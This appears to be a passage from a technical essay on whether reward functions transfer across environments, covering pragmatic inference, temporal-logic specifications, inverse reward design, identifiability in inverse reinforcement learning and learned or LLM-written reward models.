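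An instruction-following network gets its habits from a similar source, the traces of what people do, though without anyone listing the features first.

### Some of the cookies

The choice of words is evidence too. If Alice announces "I ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that she didn't eat all of them, although the sentence would be literally true if she had. Such conclusions, which go beyond the literal meaning by asking why the speaker chose those words, are called pragmatic inference. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the example with a standard model from cognitive science, the Rational Speech Acts framework, which has three parts:

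$$
\begin{aligned}
P_{L_0}(w\mid u)&\propto \mathcal{L}(u,w)\\
P_{S_1}(u\mid w)&\propto \exp\{\beta\,U(u,w)\}\\
P_{L_1}(w\mid u)&\propto P_{S_1}(u\mid w)\,P(w)
\end{aligned}
$$

u is what Alice says and w is a way the world might be. The literal listener L₀ uses only the literal meaning of u, represented by 𝓛, which is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it isn't. The speaker S₁ chooses words according to their usefulness U, and a larger β means she picks the most useful words more reliably. The pragmatic listener L₁ reasons backwards from the words to the world, starting from prior beliefs P(w).

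Suppose there were three cookies and Alice ate one, two or three, with equal probability. To the literal listener, "some" fits all three cases, so each keeps a probability of one third, while "all" fits only the case where she ate three. A word's usefulness here is the logarithm of the probability the literal listener gives to the truth after hearing it. If Alice ate one or two cookies, "some" is her only true option. If she ate three, "all" gives the truth three times the probability that "some" does, so with β = 1 she says "all" three quarters of the time.

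The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares how likely Alice was to say it in each case. She would certainly have said it after eating one or two cookies, but only a quarter of the time after eating three. The probability that she ate all three therefore falls from 33% to 11%, or to below 2% with β = 3.

The same reasoning can help with the two beds. An owner who wanted the cup in the guest room would probably have said "the guest bed", so the plain words suggest the main bedroom. But this reasoning can fail when the listener's model of the speaker is wrong. An owner who has forgotten about the guest bed wasn't choosing between the two phrases, and Alice may say "some" because she hasn't looked at the plate. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to reward functions, treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

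### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues applied this framework to a game about picking mushrooms, which come in three colours and three textures. A mushroom's reward is the sum of its features' values: green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0. A spotted green mushroom is worth 3. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and a tourist picks one mushroom per patch. The tourist doesn't need to plan, since a choice in one patch doesn't affect the next.

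A guide who knows the values gives each tourist one piece of advice. An instruction names an action, such as "take the spotted red mushroom". A tourist who interprets it literally takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2", and the tourist uses it to choose. The horizon H is the number of choices the tourist makes with that advice. The guide can see only the first patch, so a longer horizon means more choices among mushrooms the guide hasn't seen.

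Usefulness now means the reward the listener will earn, averaged over the horizon:

$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{future}}$$

The present term is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see, and the future term is the average over all 84 possible patches. For a first patch with a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom, the formula gives these values for a literal listener:

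| Advice | First patch only (H = 1) | Average future patch | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The instruction to pick a particular mushroom is best for a single choice but of little use later, because that mushroom appears in only a third of patches. If the tourist has four choices to make, it is better to warn them about blue. With ten, the best advice is about green, even though the first patch has no green mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues' simulated speakers also moved from instructions to descriptions as the number of choices grew. In a companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated speakers used only descriptions once the horizon exceeded two choices.

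In an experiment, 99 participants, counted after screening, each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. Each tourist was visiting one, two or four patches, and participants chose their advice from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. Most favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more.

Sumers and colleagues gave this advice to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would do across all possible patches. Picking at random earns 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79, while a pragmatic listener that inferred both the horizon and the values earned 0.94. It could infer the horizon because an instruction suggests the guide is thinking only of the present patch, while a description suggests a longer trip.

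Knowing the true horizon was no better, at 0.93, probably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. Assuming a horizon of one for everyone gave 0.83, and assuming four gave 0.91. A wrong assumption can do more harm. In the companion paper's simulations, a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener.

The whole improvement came from instructions. Pragmatic inference raised the average reward from an instruction by 0.42, since "take the spotted red mushroom" implies something about the values of spotted and red. It lowered the average reward from a description by 0.07. The model assumes that speakers will exaggerate if this helps the listener, so the pragmatic listener doubted statements such as "spotted is +1", but participants nearly always told the truth. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically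 and believed descriptions would have averaged a reward of about 0.97.

Advice also helped listeners that could learn from their own picking. Over 25 choices, a learner with no advice lost 12.14 points compared with always choosing the best mushroom. A learner that took the advice literally lost 10.23, and one that inferred the horizon and values from it lost 9.55. More than half of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind overall, and a literal listener kept taking it even after learning that another was probably worth more.

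These results don't show that descriptions transfer better than instructions in the usual sense of the word. An instruction in this game is a single action, whereas "Put the cup by the bed" names a goal and is more like a description, except that it gives no value. The game also has a tiny vocabulary that everyone understands, so it leaves out the difficulty of recognising a bed.

The pragmatic listener also draws conclusions from what the guide doesn't mention. After "green is +2", it considers any texture unlikely to be worth as much as +2 or −2, because the guide could have mentioned that texture instead. The same reasoning would suggest that vases matter less than cups, even though the owner may have left out the vase because everyone knows not to break one. The game can't represent that explanation, since its listeners begin with no idea which features are good or bad. Such common knowledge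 belongs in the prior P(w). Pragmatic inference can't supply it, so a robot that didn't already know to avoid vases could reason perfectly about the owner's choice of words and still break one.

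## Whether reward functions hold when the environment changes

According to the 2000 claim, a reward written for one house should also work in the next, because the dynamics aren't part of it. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) disagree in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, at least about hand-written rewards. They compare a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the policy to its output. A program should work on every input, but they point out that the numbers in a reward often have to change when the environment does.

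### A penalty that stops working

In a household version of their example, which is small enough to solve by hand, a robot has to reach a goal by one of two routes without touching anything. On the narrow route, the robot always reaches the goal but bumps into a table once on the way. On the slippery route, it slides against a wall with probability p and stays stuck permanently; otherwise, it reaches the goal without touching anything. The narrow route never fulfils the task and the slippery route does so with probability 1 − p, so the slippery route is the right choice for any p below 1.

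Suppose the programmer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step in contact with an obstacle, with a discount factor of 0.8. The goal is two steps away, so the two routes are worth

$$V_{\text{narrow}}=0.64-0.8r$$

$$V_{\text{slippery}}=0.64(1-p)-p\,r\,(0.8+0.8^2+0.8^3+\dots)=0.64(1-p)-4pr$$

For p below 0.2, the robot prefers the slippery route if

$$r>\frac{0.64\,p}{0.8-4p}$$

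At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. A programmer who chooses a penalty of 0.2 will see the right behaviour in the first house, but the robot will switch to the narrow route once p exceeds about 0.11. At p = 0.19, the penalty has to be above 3. When p is 0.2 or higher, no positive penalty works, because raising it lowers the expected reward of the slippery route at least as much as that of the narrow one.

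The reward depends on the discounted number of steps the agent spends in contact with obstacles, but success at the task depends only on whether it touches one at all. With this discount factor (γ = 0.8), being stuck against an obstacle forever is penalized as much as five bumps, so a 20% chance of getting stuck is as bad as one certain bump. In general, the penalty stops favoring the risk over the certain bump once the probability p of slipping and getting stuck reaches 1 − γ. A higher γ makes the problem worse, since at γ = 0.99 a slip probability of 1% is enough.

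Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentive here. That is true if every obstacle has the same penalty. A programmer with a map of the house could penalise hitting the table more than hitting the wall, but a house with the wall on the narrow route and the table on the slippery one would need the opposite. The 2000 claim still holds in a narrow sense, because the same reward defines the same trade-off between bumps and the goal in every house. But that trade-off was never quite the task the programmer had in mind, and the difference wasn't visible in the first house.

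### A formula instead of a penalty

The remedy that Littman and colleagues propose is to write the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". If b means "touching an obstacle" and g means "at the goal", the task is

$$\neg b\;\mathcal{U}\;g$$

which reads "not b until g". The agent then maximises the probability that its run satisfies the formula. The narrow route has probability 0 and the slippery route 1 − p, so the formula gives the right answer for every p below 1, without a penalty to tune.

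However, tasks specified in ordinary temporal logic are sometimes impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the task is to stay in a room forever, and each of two actions keeps the robot there with some probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the robot is certain to satisfy the formula, but if it is 0.999999, the probability of satisfying it is 0 because the robot will eventually leave. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 from one slightly below it.

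Littman and colleagues therefore let each operator expire with a constant probability at every step, so that "always" means "until the operator expires". With a 10% chance of expiry at each step, an action that fails once in a thousand steps has about a 0.99 probability of satisfying the formula, and small errors in the robot's estimates no longer matter much.

In practice the formula becomes a reward with memory, much like a reward machine. In the example, the memory only has to record whether the robot has touched anything yet. The reward can then penalize only the first contact, so the specification no longer depends on p.

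Someone still has to choose the expiry rate, and it brings back some dependence on the house. With a 10% chance of expiry per step, two extra steps multiply the chance of success by 0.9², or 0.81. The robot will therefore choose a ten-step route with a 15% risk of collision over a twelve-step route with no risk. A lower expiry rate would fix this but slow down learning. The formula also requires a way to detect when b and g are true, just as the cup reward required a cup detector.

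### How well agents follow unfamiliar formulas

A formula with a fixed meaning is useful only if an agent can act on it. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for training agents that take a temporal-logic formula as input, as an instruction-conditioned policy takes a sentence. One formula requires the agent to reach a magenta zone while avoiding green and yellow zones, and then a blue zone while avoiding green ones. The letters or zones are in new random places in every episode.

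The table gives success rates in per cent, first on formulas like those in training and then on unfamiliar ones, which are often longer.

| Method | Letters on a grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| DeepLTL | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| LTL2Action | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |

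All five methods receive equally exact specifications and train on the same reward, which is 1 for reaching a required zone and −1 for entering a forbidden one. The differences in their results therefore come from how each method interprets the specification. LTL2Action feeds the whole remaining formula into a neural network, which has to process structures it has never encountered. GenZ-LTL breaks the formula into subgoals and gives its policy only the current one, so the policy handles a long, unfamiliar formula as a series of short, familiar ones.

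Tasks without an end were harder for most methods. In one such task, agents had to keep returning to two coloured zones without ever entering two others. DeepLTL agents entered a forbidden zone in 34% of runs and GCRL-LTL agents in 46%, compared with 4% for GenZ-LTL, the only one of the three methods that models safety constraints explicitly.

Success also fell with more complicated robots, with camera images instead of distance sensors, and with moving zones. Guo and colleagues seem to have trained separate agents for each setting, so the results show how hard each setting is to learn, not how well an agent trained in one performs in another. The benchmark also supplies the correct zone labels, which a household robot would have to work out itself.

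### A written reward as evidence

Temporal logic doesn't help with situations the designer didn't anticipate. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) can help, because it treats the written reward as evidence of intent only in the environments the designer had in mind.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a pot of gold, preferably on dirt paths and not across grass. Its designer, Alice, doesn't expect lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. In a landscape with lava, an ordinary optimiser will walk straight through it if that is the shortest way. Inverse reward design instead asks how likely Alice was to write this reward given each thing she might have wanted:

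$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\{\beta\,V_w(\tilde w,\tilde M)\}$$

Here w̃ is the written reward, M̃ is the environment Alice had in mind, and w is a possible true reward. V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, judged by w, and a larger β means a more careful designer. Combining this with prior beliefs about w gives a probability for each possible true reward.

What we can infer from a reward function about its designer's preferences depends on the environment she had in mind. Suppose a designer is equally likely to care about vases or not, and could have written a reward for the cup alone or one that also penalises broken vases. She wrote the cup reward. If the house she had in mind had no vase, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice is no evidence of whether she cares about vases, and the probability that she does stays at 50%.

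Suppose that house had a vase on the ten-step route and a twelve-step route around it, and that breaking the vase would reduce the discounted reward by 1 for a designer who cares about it. With β = 5, such a designer would write the cup reward less than 1% of the time, while an indifferent one would write it about half the time. Seeing the cup reward therefore lowers the probability that the designer cares about the vase to about 1%.

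When many reward functions remain plausible, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of them, which keeps it out of the lava. But this caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things in general, so it could avoid a harmless new carpet as well. The method also requires specifying which environments the designer considered and including lava among the robot's features.

### Shaped rewards

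The main obstacle to transferring inferred rewards is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. The recovered reward may differ from the true one in ways that did not matter in the house where the expert worked.

The most important of these differences is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

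Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

In potential shaping, each later state's potential Φ is added once and subtracted one step later with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. Every run from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, whatever the agent does, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This sum doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the shaped reward is as good as the original under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards agree on every comparison between probability distributions over runs only if they differ by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

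The trouble starts when the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning. The shaping term then has to use an average over the next states:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This contains p, the old dynamics. If the new dynamics are q, the terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder of

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-q(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Phi(s')$$

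which the agent will treat as a real reward.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. In the old house, turning left leads to the bedroom and turning right to the kitchen, and the run ends in either room. The true reward is 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right is worth 0. An algorithm that watches an expert there might instead recover a reward of 1 for the bedroom, 5 for the kitchen and −4.5 for turning right. Both turns keep the same values in the old house, because the −4.5 for turning right cancels the kitchen's reward of 5, which is discounted to 4.5.

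In a new house, the rooms are swapped. Turning left now leads to the kitchen without the charge and is worth 4.5, while turning right leads to the bedroom and is worth −4.5 + 0.9 = −3.6. So the robot takes the cup to the kitchen, even though the recovered reward explained the expert's behaviour perfectly.

If the penalty had been for entering the kitchen rather than for turning right, the reward would have transferred. But we can't tell from the expert's behaviour which one was penalised, because turning right in the old house always meant entering the kitchen. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard models of how experts act, the expert's behaviour in one environment isn't enough to guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in another, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, provided the agent's actions have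 some effect on what happens next.

In the worst case, a recovered reward can fail even when the environment changes only slightly. Suppose the reward gives 4,500 for turning right and −5,000 for the kitchen, which again cancel in the old house. If the robot now misses the kitchen once in a thousand tries and ends up in an empty hall, turning right is worth 4.5 on average, five times as much as the bedroom. Few algorithms would choose such a reward, since most favor small or simple ones. The theorems describe what the evidence can guarantee, so an algorithm with a sensible way of choosing among rewards may do better than they suggest.

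### Two experts

More can be learned from experts who work under different dynamics. Most of the theorems assume an expert who takes better actions more often, but not always. How much more often shows how much better the expert considers them, whereas an expert who never made a poor choice would only reveal which action was best. If λ measures the randomness, π is the expert's policy and v is its value function (which here includes a bonus for varied behaviour), the reward must satisfy

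$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

An observer who knows the policy and the dynamics still doesn't know v, which assigns a number to each state. As Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) recount in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, any choice of v gives a reward that explains the policy. Changing v amounts to potential shaping.

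A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics provides a second equation of this kind, with its own unknown v. Since both must give the same r, most combinations of the two value functions drop out. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, let I be the identity matrix and let |S| be the number of states. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if

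$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_n} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_n}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and its rank is the number of independent constraints on those values. The one missing constraint means that the same constant can be added to every reward, which never changes the best policy in these endless tasks. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 cases with 18 states and random dynamics, and the condition held in all of them. On a grid of 100 squares, having one expert's moves go astray more often than the other's was enough. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one gives future rewards more weight than the other does.

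The condition can never hold if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An extra reward for sunny days affects every policy equally, so observing more experts can't reveal whether it exists. For the same reason, it is harmless until the agent is given control over that part of the environment. For example, a robot with an unnoticed reward for warm rooms would behave normally in any house where it couldn't control the thermostat.

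A reward can therefore transfer without being completely recovered. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition under which every reward that fits the observed experts produces optimal behaviour in a given new environment. Roughly, observing an expert in the new environment must add no information about the reward. In a grid world where wind pushed the agent, no number of experts could identify the reward, but four experts with different wind patterns were enough for the recovered reward to work under other wind patterns.

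Knowing the form of the reward also helps. If the reward is known to depend only on the state, observing a single expert can be enough to identify it, as long as the actions have sufficiently different effects. This assumption would have excluded the charge for turning right. In a model of a firm's investments, observing two experts wasn't enough to identify an unrestricted reward, but it was enough to identify the reward exactly when the algorithm restricted it to a weighted sum of three given quantities, such as the firm's sales.

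### A recovered reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. In practice the observer has only demonstrations, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly the condition can then fail.

The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. For the first expert, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. For the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Suppose the algorithm recovers the negative of the true reward, which is −1 in state 1.

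This reward fits the first expert perfectly, because that expert's actions have no effect and it acts at random whatever it wants. The second expert's actions have a very slight effect, and the negative reward fits them almost perfectly if β is small. With β = 0.01, an expert who likes state 1 takes the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and one who dislikes state 1 takes it about 49.8% of the time. It would take tens of thousands of observations to tell the two apart. The rank condition still holds for any β above zero, because it depends only on whether the experts' dynamics differ in the right way, not on how much they differ.

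Under the new dynamics, one action in state 0 keeps the agent there, the other takes it to state 1, and it can never leave state 1. The agent with the negative reward nearly always stays in state 0, as far as possible from what the experts wanted. Its average loss is about 4.81, out of roughly 16 that an optimal agent would get (both figures include the bonus for varied behaviour). The whole loss comes from the half of the runs that start in state 0. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a loss of about 1.1, while the dynamics described here reproduce the 4.81.)

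### When an inferred reward does transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each expert's demonstrations confine the reward to a band, which is narrower when they reveal the policy more accurately. If two bands cross at a steep angle, they overlap in a small patch around the true reward. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin and can include both the true reward and its negative.

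With at least two experts, they prove that the loss under any new dynamics is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where ε̂ is the most that either expert seems to lose by the standard of the recovered reward, θ is the angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. In the two-state example, θ shrinks along with β, which is why a nearly perfect fit meant so little.

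With one expert, a guarantee still holds for dynamics close to the original ones, but it weakens as the difference grows. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result about small changes because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms. Limiting the rewards rules out cases where a very large hidden reward magnifies the effect of a small change.

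The constants make the bounds very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1, and an ordinary amount of the most common type of randomness in the expert, one factor in the two-expert bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the bounds as sufficient conditions for the worst case. Their experiments are more encouraging. They recovered rewards from two experts in a grid world, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and tested them with a south wind and in still air with the agent's controls shifted. The rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the experts' dynamics more different. But each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, which is a lot for a person to give by hand.

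### Choosing where to watch the expert

If different dynamics reveal different parts of a reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues published a method for doing so. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests them under whichever dynamics would reveal most about the parts that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. After the first phase, the guaranteed worst loss falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside that set, some error may persist regardless of the number of demonstrations, because none of the available dynamics reveals the relevant part of the reward.

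The experiments used sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, the algorithm needed only 20 demonstrations to perform as well as one that went through the mazes in turn and used 100, which is the reported fivefold reduction. But the guarantees depend on the warm-up, and the version that includes it needed about 60 demonstrations to reach the same performance.

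The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes, in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the non-goal squares. A demonstration in a solvable maze reveals less about this because the expert heads for a goal.

Villin and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with copied policies, which makes theirs one of the few direct tests of the claim made in 2000. They gave each method 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, then tested it on 1,000 unfamiliar dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two of the training dynamics, while in the "unevenly different" sets some pairs were much closer than others.

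| Method | Demonstrations from | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, active choice without warm-up | chosen dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, active choice with warm-up | chosen dynamics | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Inferred reward | all dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy trained to be robust | several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloned policy | one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
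| Inferred reward | one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With demonstrations from many dynamics, the inferred rewards did better than the policy trained to be robust, which is consistent with the claim. With demonstrations from only one, the cloned policy did better than the inferred reward. The reward came with an optimiser that could plan for each new environment, but planning precisely for a wrong reward can give worse results than repeating the demonstrated behaviour.

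This test put the single-expert reward at a disadvantage because the algorithm allowed rewards to depend on actions as well as states. The environments were also tiny, the dynamics were known, and the expert behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Real experts don't behave this way, and Skalse and Abate show that the standard methods tolerate very few kinds of error in the assumed model of the expert, and do not tolerate errors about the discount factor or the dynamics.

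### What the claim of 2000 needs

A hand-written reward function transfers only if it matches the task in every environment where people will use it, not just the one where they tested it. Some tasks need a reward with memory, and no ordinary reward can specify others, such as "always be able to return". The detectors and the optimiser must also work in the new environment, and the discount factor must still suit the task.

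An inferred reward transfers to new dynamics only if the demonstrations also determine every part of it that affects behaviour there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a proof that exact transfer to all possible dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Learning the reward this precisely usually requires demonstrations from experts working under clearly different dynamics, or prior knowledge of what the reward can depend on. The claim that rewards transfer is least secure when they are inferred from one expert in one environment, as Ng and Russell proposed.

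## The same commands learned as rewards and as policies

A network trained on many commands in many houses has more evidence about the right reward than an algorithm given one expert's demonstrations in one house, because a reward that fits one house by chance will fail in the others. In 2018 and 2019, two teams trained networks that output a reward for any sentence in a small language, then changed the environment to test whether the reward transferred better than a policy for the same commands. Both studies are dated, since their networks were small and learned everything from scratch, but they still seem to be the most direct comparisons of the two approaches.

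### Red squares that stopped moving

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that could carry coloured blocks around a grid. Each instruction described how the blocks should end up, for example with a red circle directly above a blue square. A reward model and a policy learned together. The reward model estimated, from the grid and the instruction, the probability that the blocks were arranged as described. The policy received a reward of 1 at every step where that probability was above one half, and learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as it could.

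The reward model learned from finished grids paired with their instructions, which counted as successes, and from the policy's own attempts, which all counted as failures. As the policy improved, more of its attempts were correct but still counted as failures, which began to degrade the reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of attempts that the reward model scored highest. With that change, the policy succeeded 99.5% of the time on 990 instructions, close to the 99.9% achieved by the best policy trained on a hand-written reward. In a separate run, the policy did as well on instructions held back from training as on those used in training.

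A second set of tasks was closer to the intended use, because its reward would be tedious to write by hand. It had 36 instructions, such as building an L shape from red blocks, but 390 million grids would satisfy them. The shape can be anywhere and face any direction, and the other blocks can be anywhere else. The reward model was trained on 100,000 of these grids, about one in 3,900. The researchers judged the results by eye and found the right shape in 58% of attempts. The rate was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks needed and 24% when four others were in the way.

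The researchers tested transfer on the 990 instructions about pairs of objects. They made red squares immovable, but nearly all the instructions were still possible because the agent could usually move the other block. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards in the changed world, and the success rate rose to 69.3%.

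The reward model judged only how a grid looked, so changing which blocks could move didn't make its judgments wrong. The policy had learned particular ways of moving blocks, some of which no longer worked. But practice recovered only 17 of the 46 lost percentage points. The shortfall could come from errors in the reward model or from too little practice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The experiment was also an easy test of the reward model's recognition, because the changed grids looked exactly like the old ones.

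### Seventy-six houses

Fu and colleagues used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, about half of which involved going somewhere and half moving an object. They trained the networks on 1,004 of these tasks, then tested them on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses.

Their reward network takes the command and four small images, one for each compass direction, and returns a number. Every pixel already carries a label such as "bed", so the network doesn't have to recognise objects from raw camera pictures. It learned by inverse reinforcement learning from ten demonstrations per task. At each training step, an exact planner works out how an agent would behave under the current reward, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

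$$\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_{D}(s,a)-\rho_{\theta}(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta\big(o(s),a,\ell\big)$$

Here ρ<sub>D</sub> is how often the expert takes action a in state s, ρ<sub>θ</sub> is how often the planner's agent does, o(s) is what the robot sees in that state, and ℓ is the command. The reward rises where the expert goes more often than the agent and falls where it goes less often. Training requires a map of each house, but the finished network needs only images and a command, so it can score behaviour in an unmapped house.

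For comparison, a nearly identical network learned a policy by copying the planner's best actions. A third network learned to reproduce the true reward directly. This wouldn't be possible in practice, but it gives an upper limit. The table shows success rates in per cent, with an exact planner using each reward.

| What the network learned | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
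| Policy copied from the planner | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward inferred from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The inferred reward led to success just over half as often in new houses as in training, and the copied policy about a fifth as often. On tasks that involved moving an object, the inferred reward led to success 32.1% of the time in new houses, while the copied policy never succeeded. Success also depended on how the reward was inferred. Another method, which trained a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and used its output as the reward, also scored 66.9% in training but only 28.3% in new houses.

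However, the comparison gave the reward an advantage. The copied policy observed only its immediate surroundings and had no memory, so in an unfamiliar hallway it had no information about which door led to the bedroom. The planner had the position of every wall. Some of the gap between 8.5% and 36.4% therefore comes from the map. The copied policy also did poorly in the houses where it had trained, which suggests that it hadn't learned the tasks properly.

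Fu and colleagues then replaced the planner with a standard trial-and-error algorithm, which is what a robot without a map would have to use.

| Reward, tested in new houses | Exact planner | Trial and error | Trial and error with extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from demonstrations | 36.4 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Fitted to the true reward | 65.7 | 9.2 | 57.5 |

Without a map, the inferred reward did no better than the copied policy, which needed no practice. The extra help was potential shaping, which used the true value of each state as its potential, so the agent got feedback at every step on whether it was getting closer. Computing those values requires the dynamics of the new house, and anyone who has the dynamics could run the planner instead.

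Even the fitted reward gave only 9.2% with unaided trial and error, which hardly ever finds a reward that comes only at the goal. Extra help fixed this for the fitted reward but not for the inferred one. Fu and colleagues suggest that inferred rewards include small rewards in the wrong places. These don't mislead a planner, which takes the large reward at the goal into account, but they do mislead an agent that hasn't found the goal yet.

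The learned reward transferred better than the policy, but only for a user who could plan in the new house or accept a lot of slow and possibly unsafe practice there.

### Rewards written as code

Fu and colleagues' networks had to learn what "bedroom" meant from about a thousand tasks. Large language models have already learned such words, and in 2023 researchers began using these models to write the reward function.

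*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), from Google DeepMind, argues that language models should write rewards rather than low-level robot actions, because those actions depend on the hardware and rarely appear in the models' training text, while the terms of a reward have meanings that words can describe. The language model sets the parameters of a reward, and a planner optimises it in real time. The user watches the result and can correct it in words. Planning avoids the trial and error at which Fu and colleagues' agents failed, but it requires a physical model of the robot and its surroundings.

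*Eureka* (2023) goes further by having the language model write the whole reward as a program. The system trains a policy on each program, reports the training results to the language model, and asks for better versions. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in a second set involving dexterous hands. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, even when they worked better.

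That weak correlation matters for transfer. If two very different rewards can both produce good behaviour, much of each reward program probably consists of hints that help one robot learn in one simulator. The search selects programs for how well they train that robot, so the program it selects may not be the best one for a different robot or room.

Reward code also needs inputs such as the exact position of a drawer. A simulator can supply these, but they are hard to get in a real kitchen, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReWiND*. They instead use a reward model that needs only a video and a sentence.

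### Reward models that read the command

Zhang and colleagues' reward model estimates from video how much of the commanded task a robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The training target is the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% progress. A video paired with the wrong command has a target of 0. Since demonstrations contain almost no failures, the researchers made some by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it.

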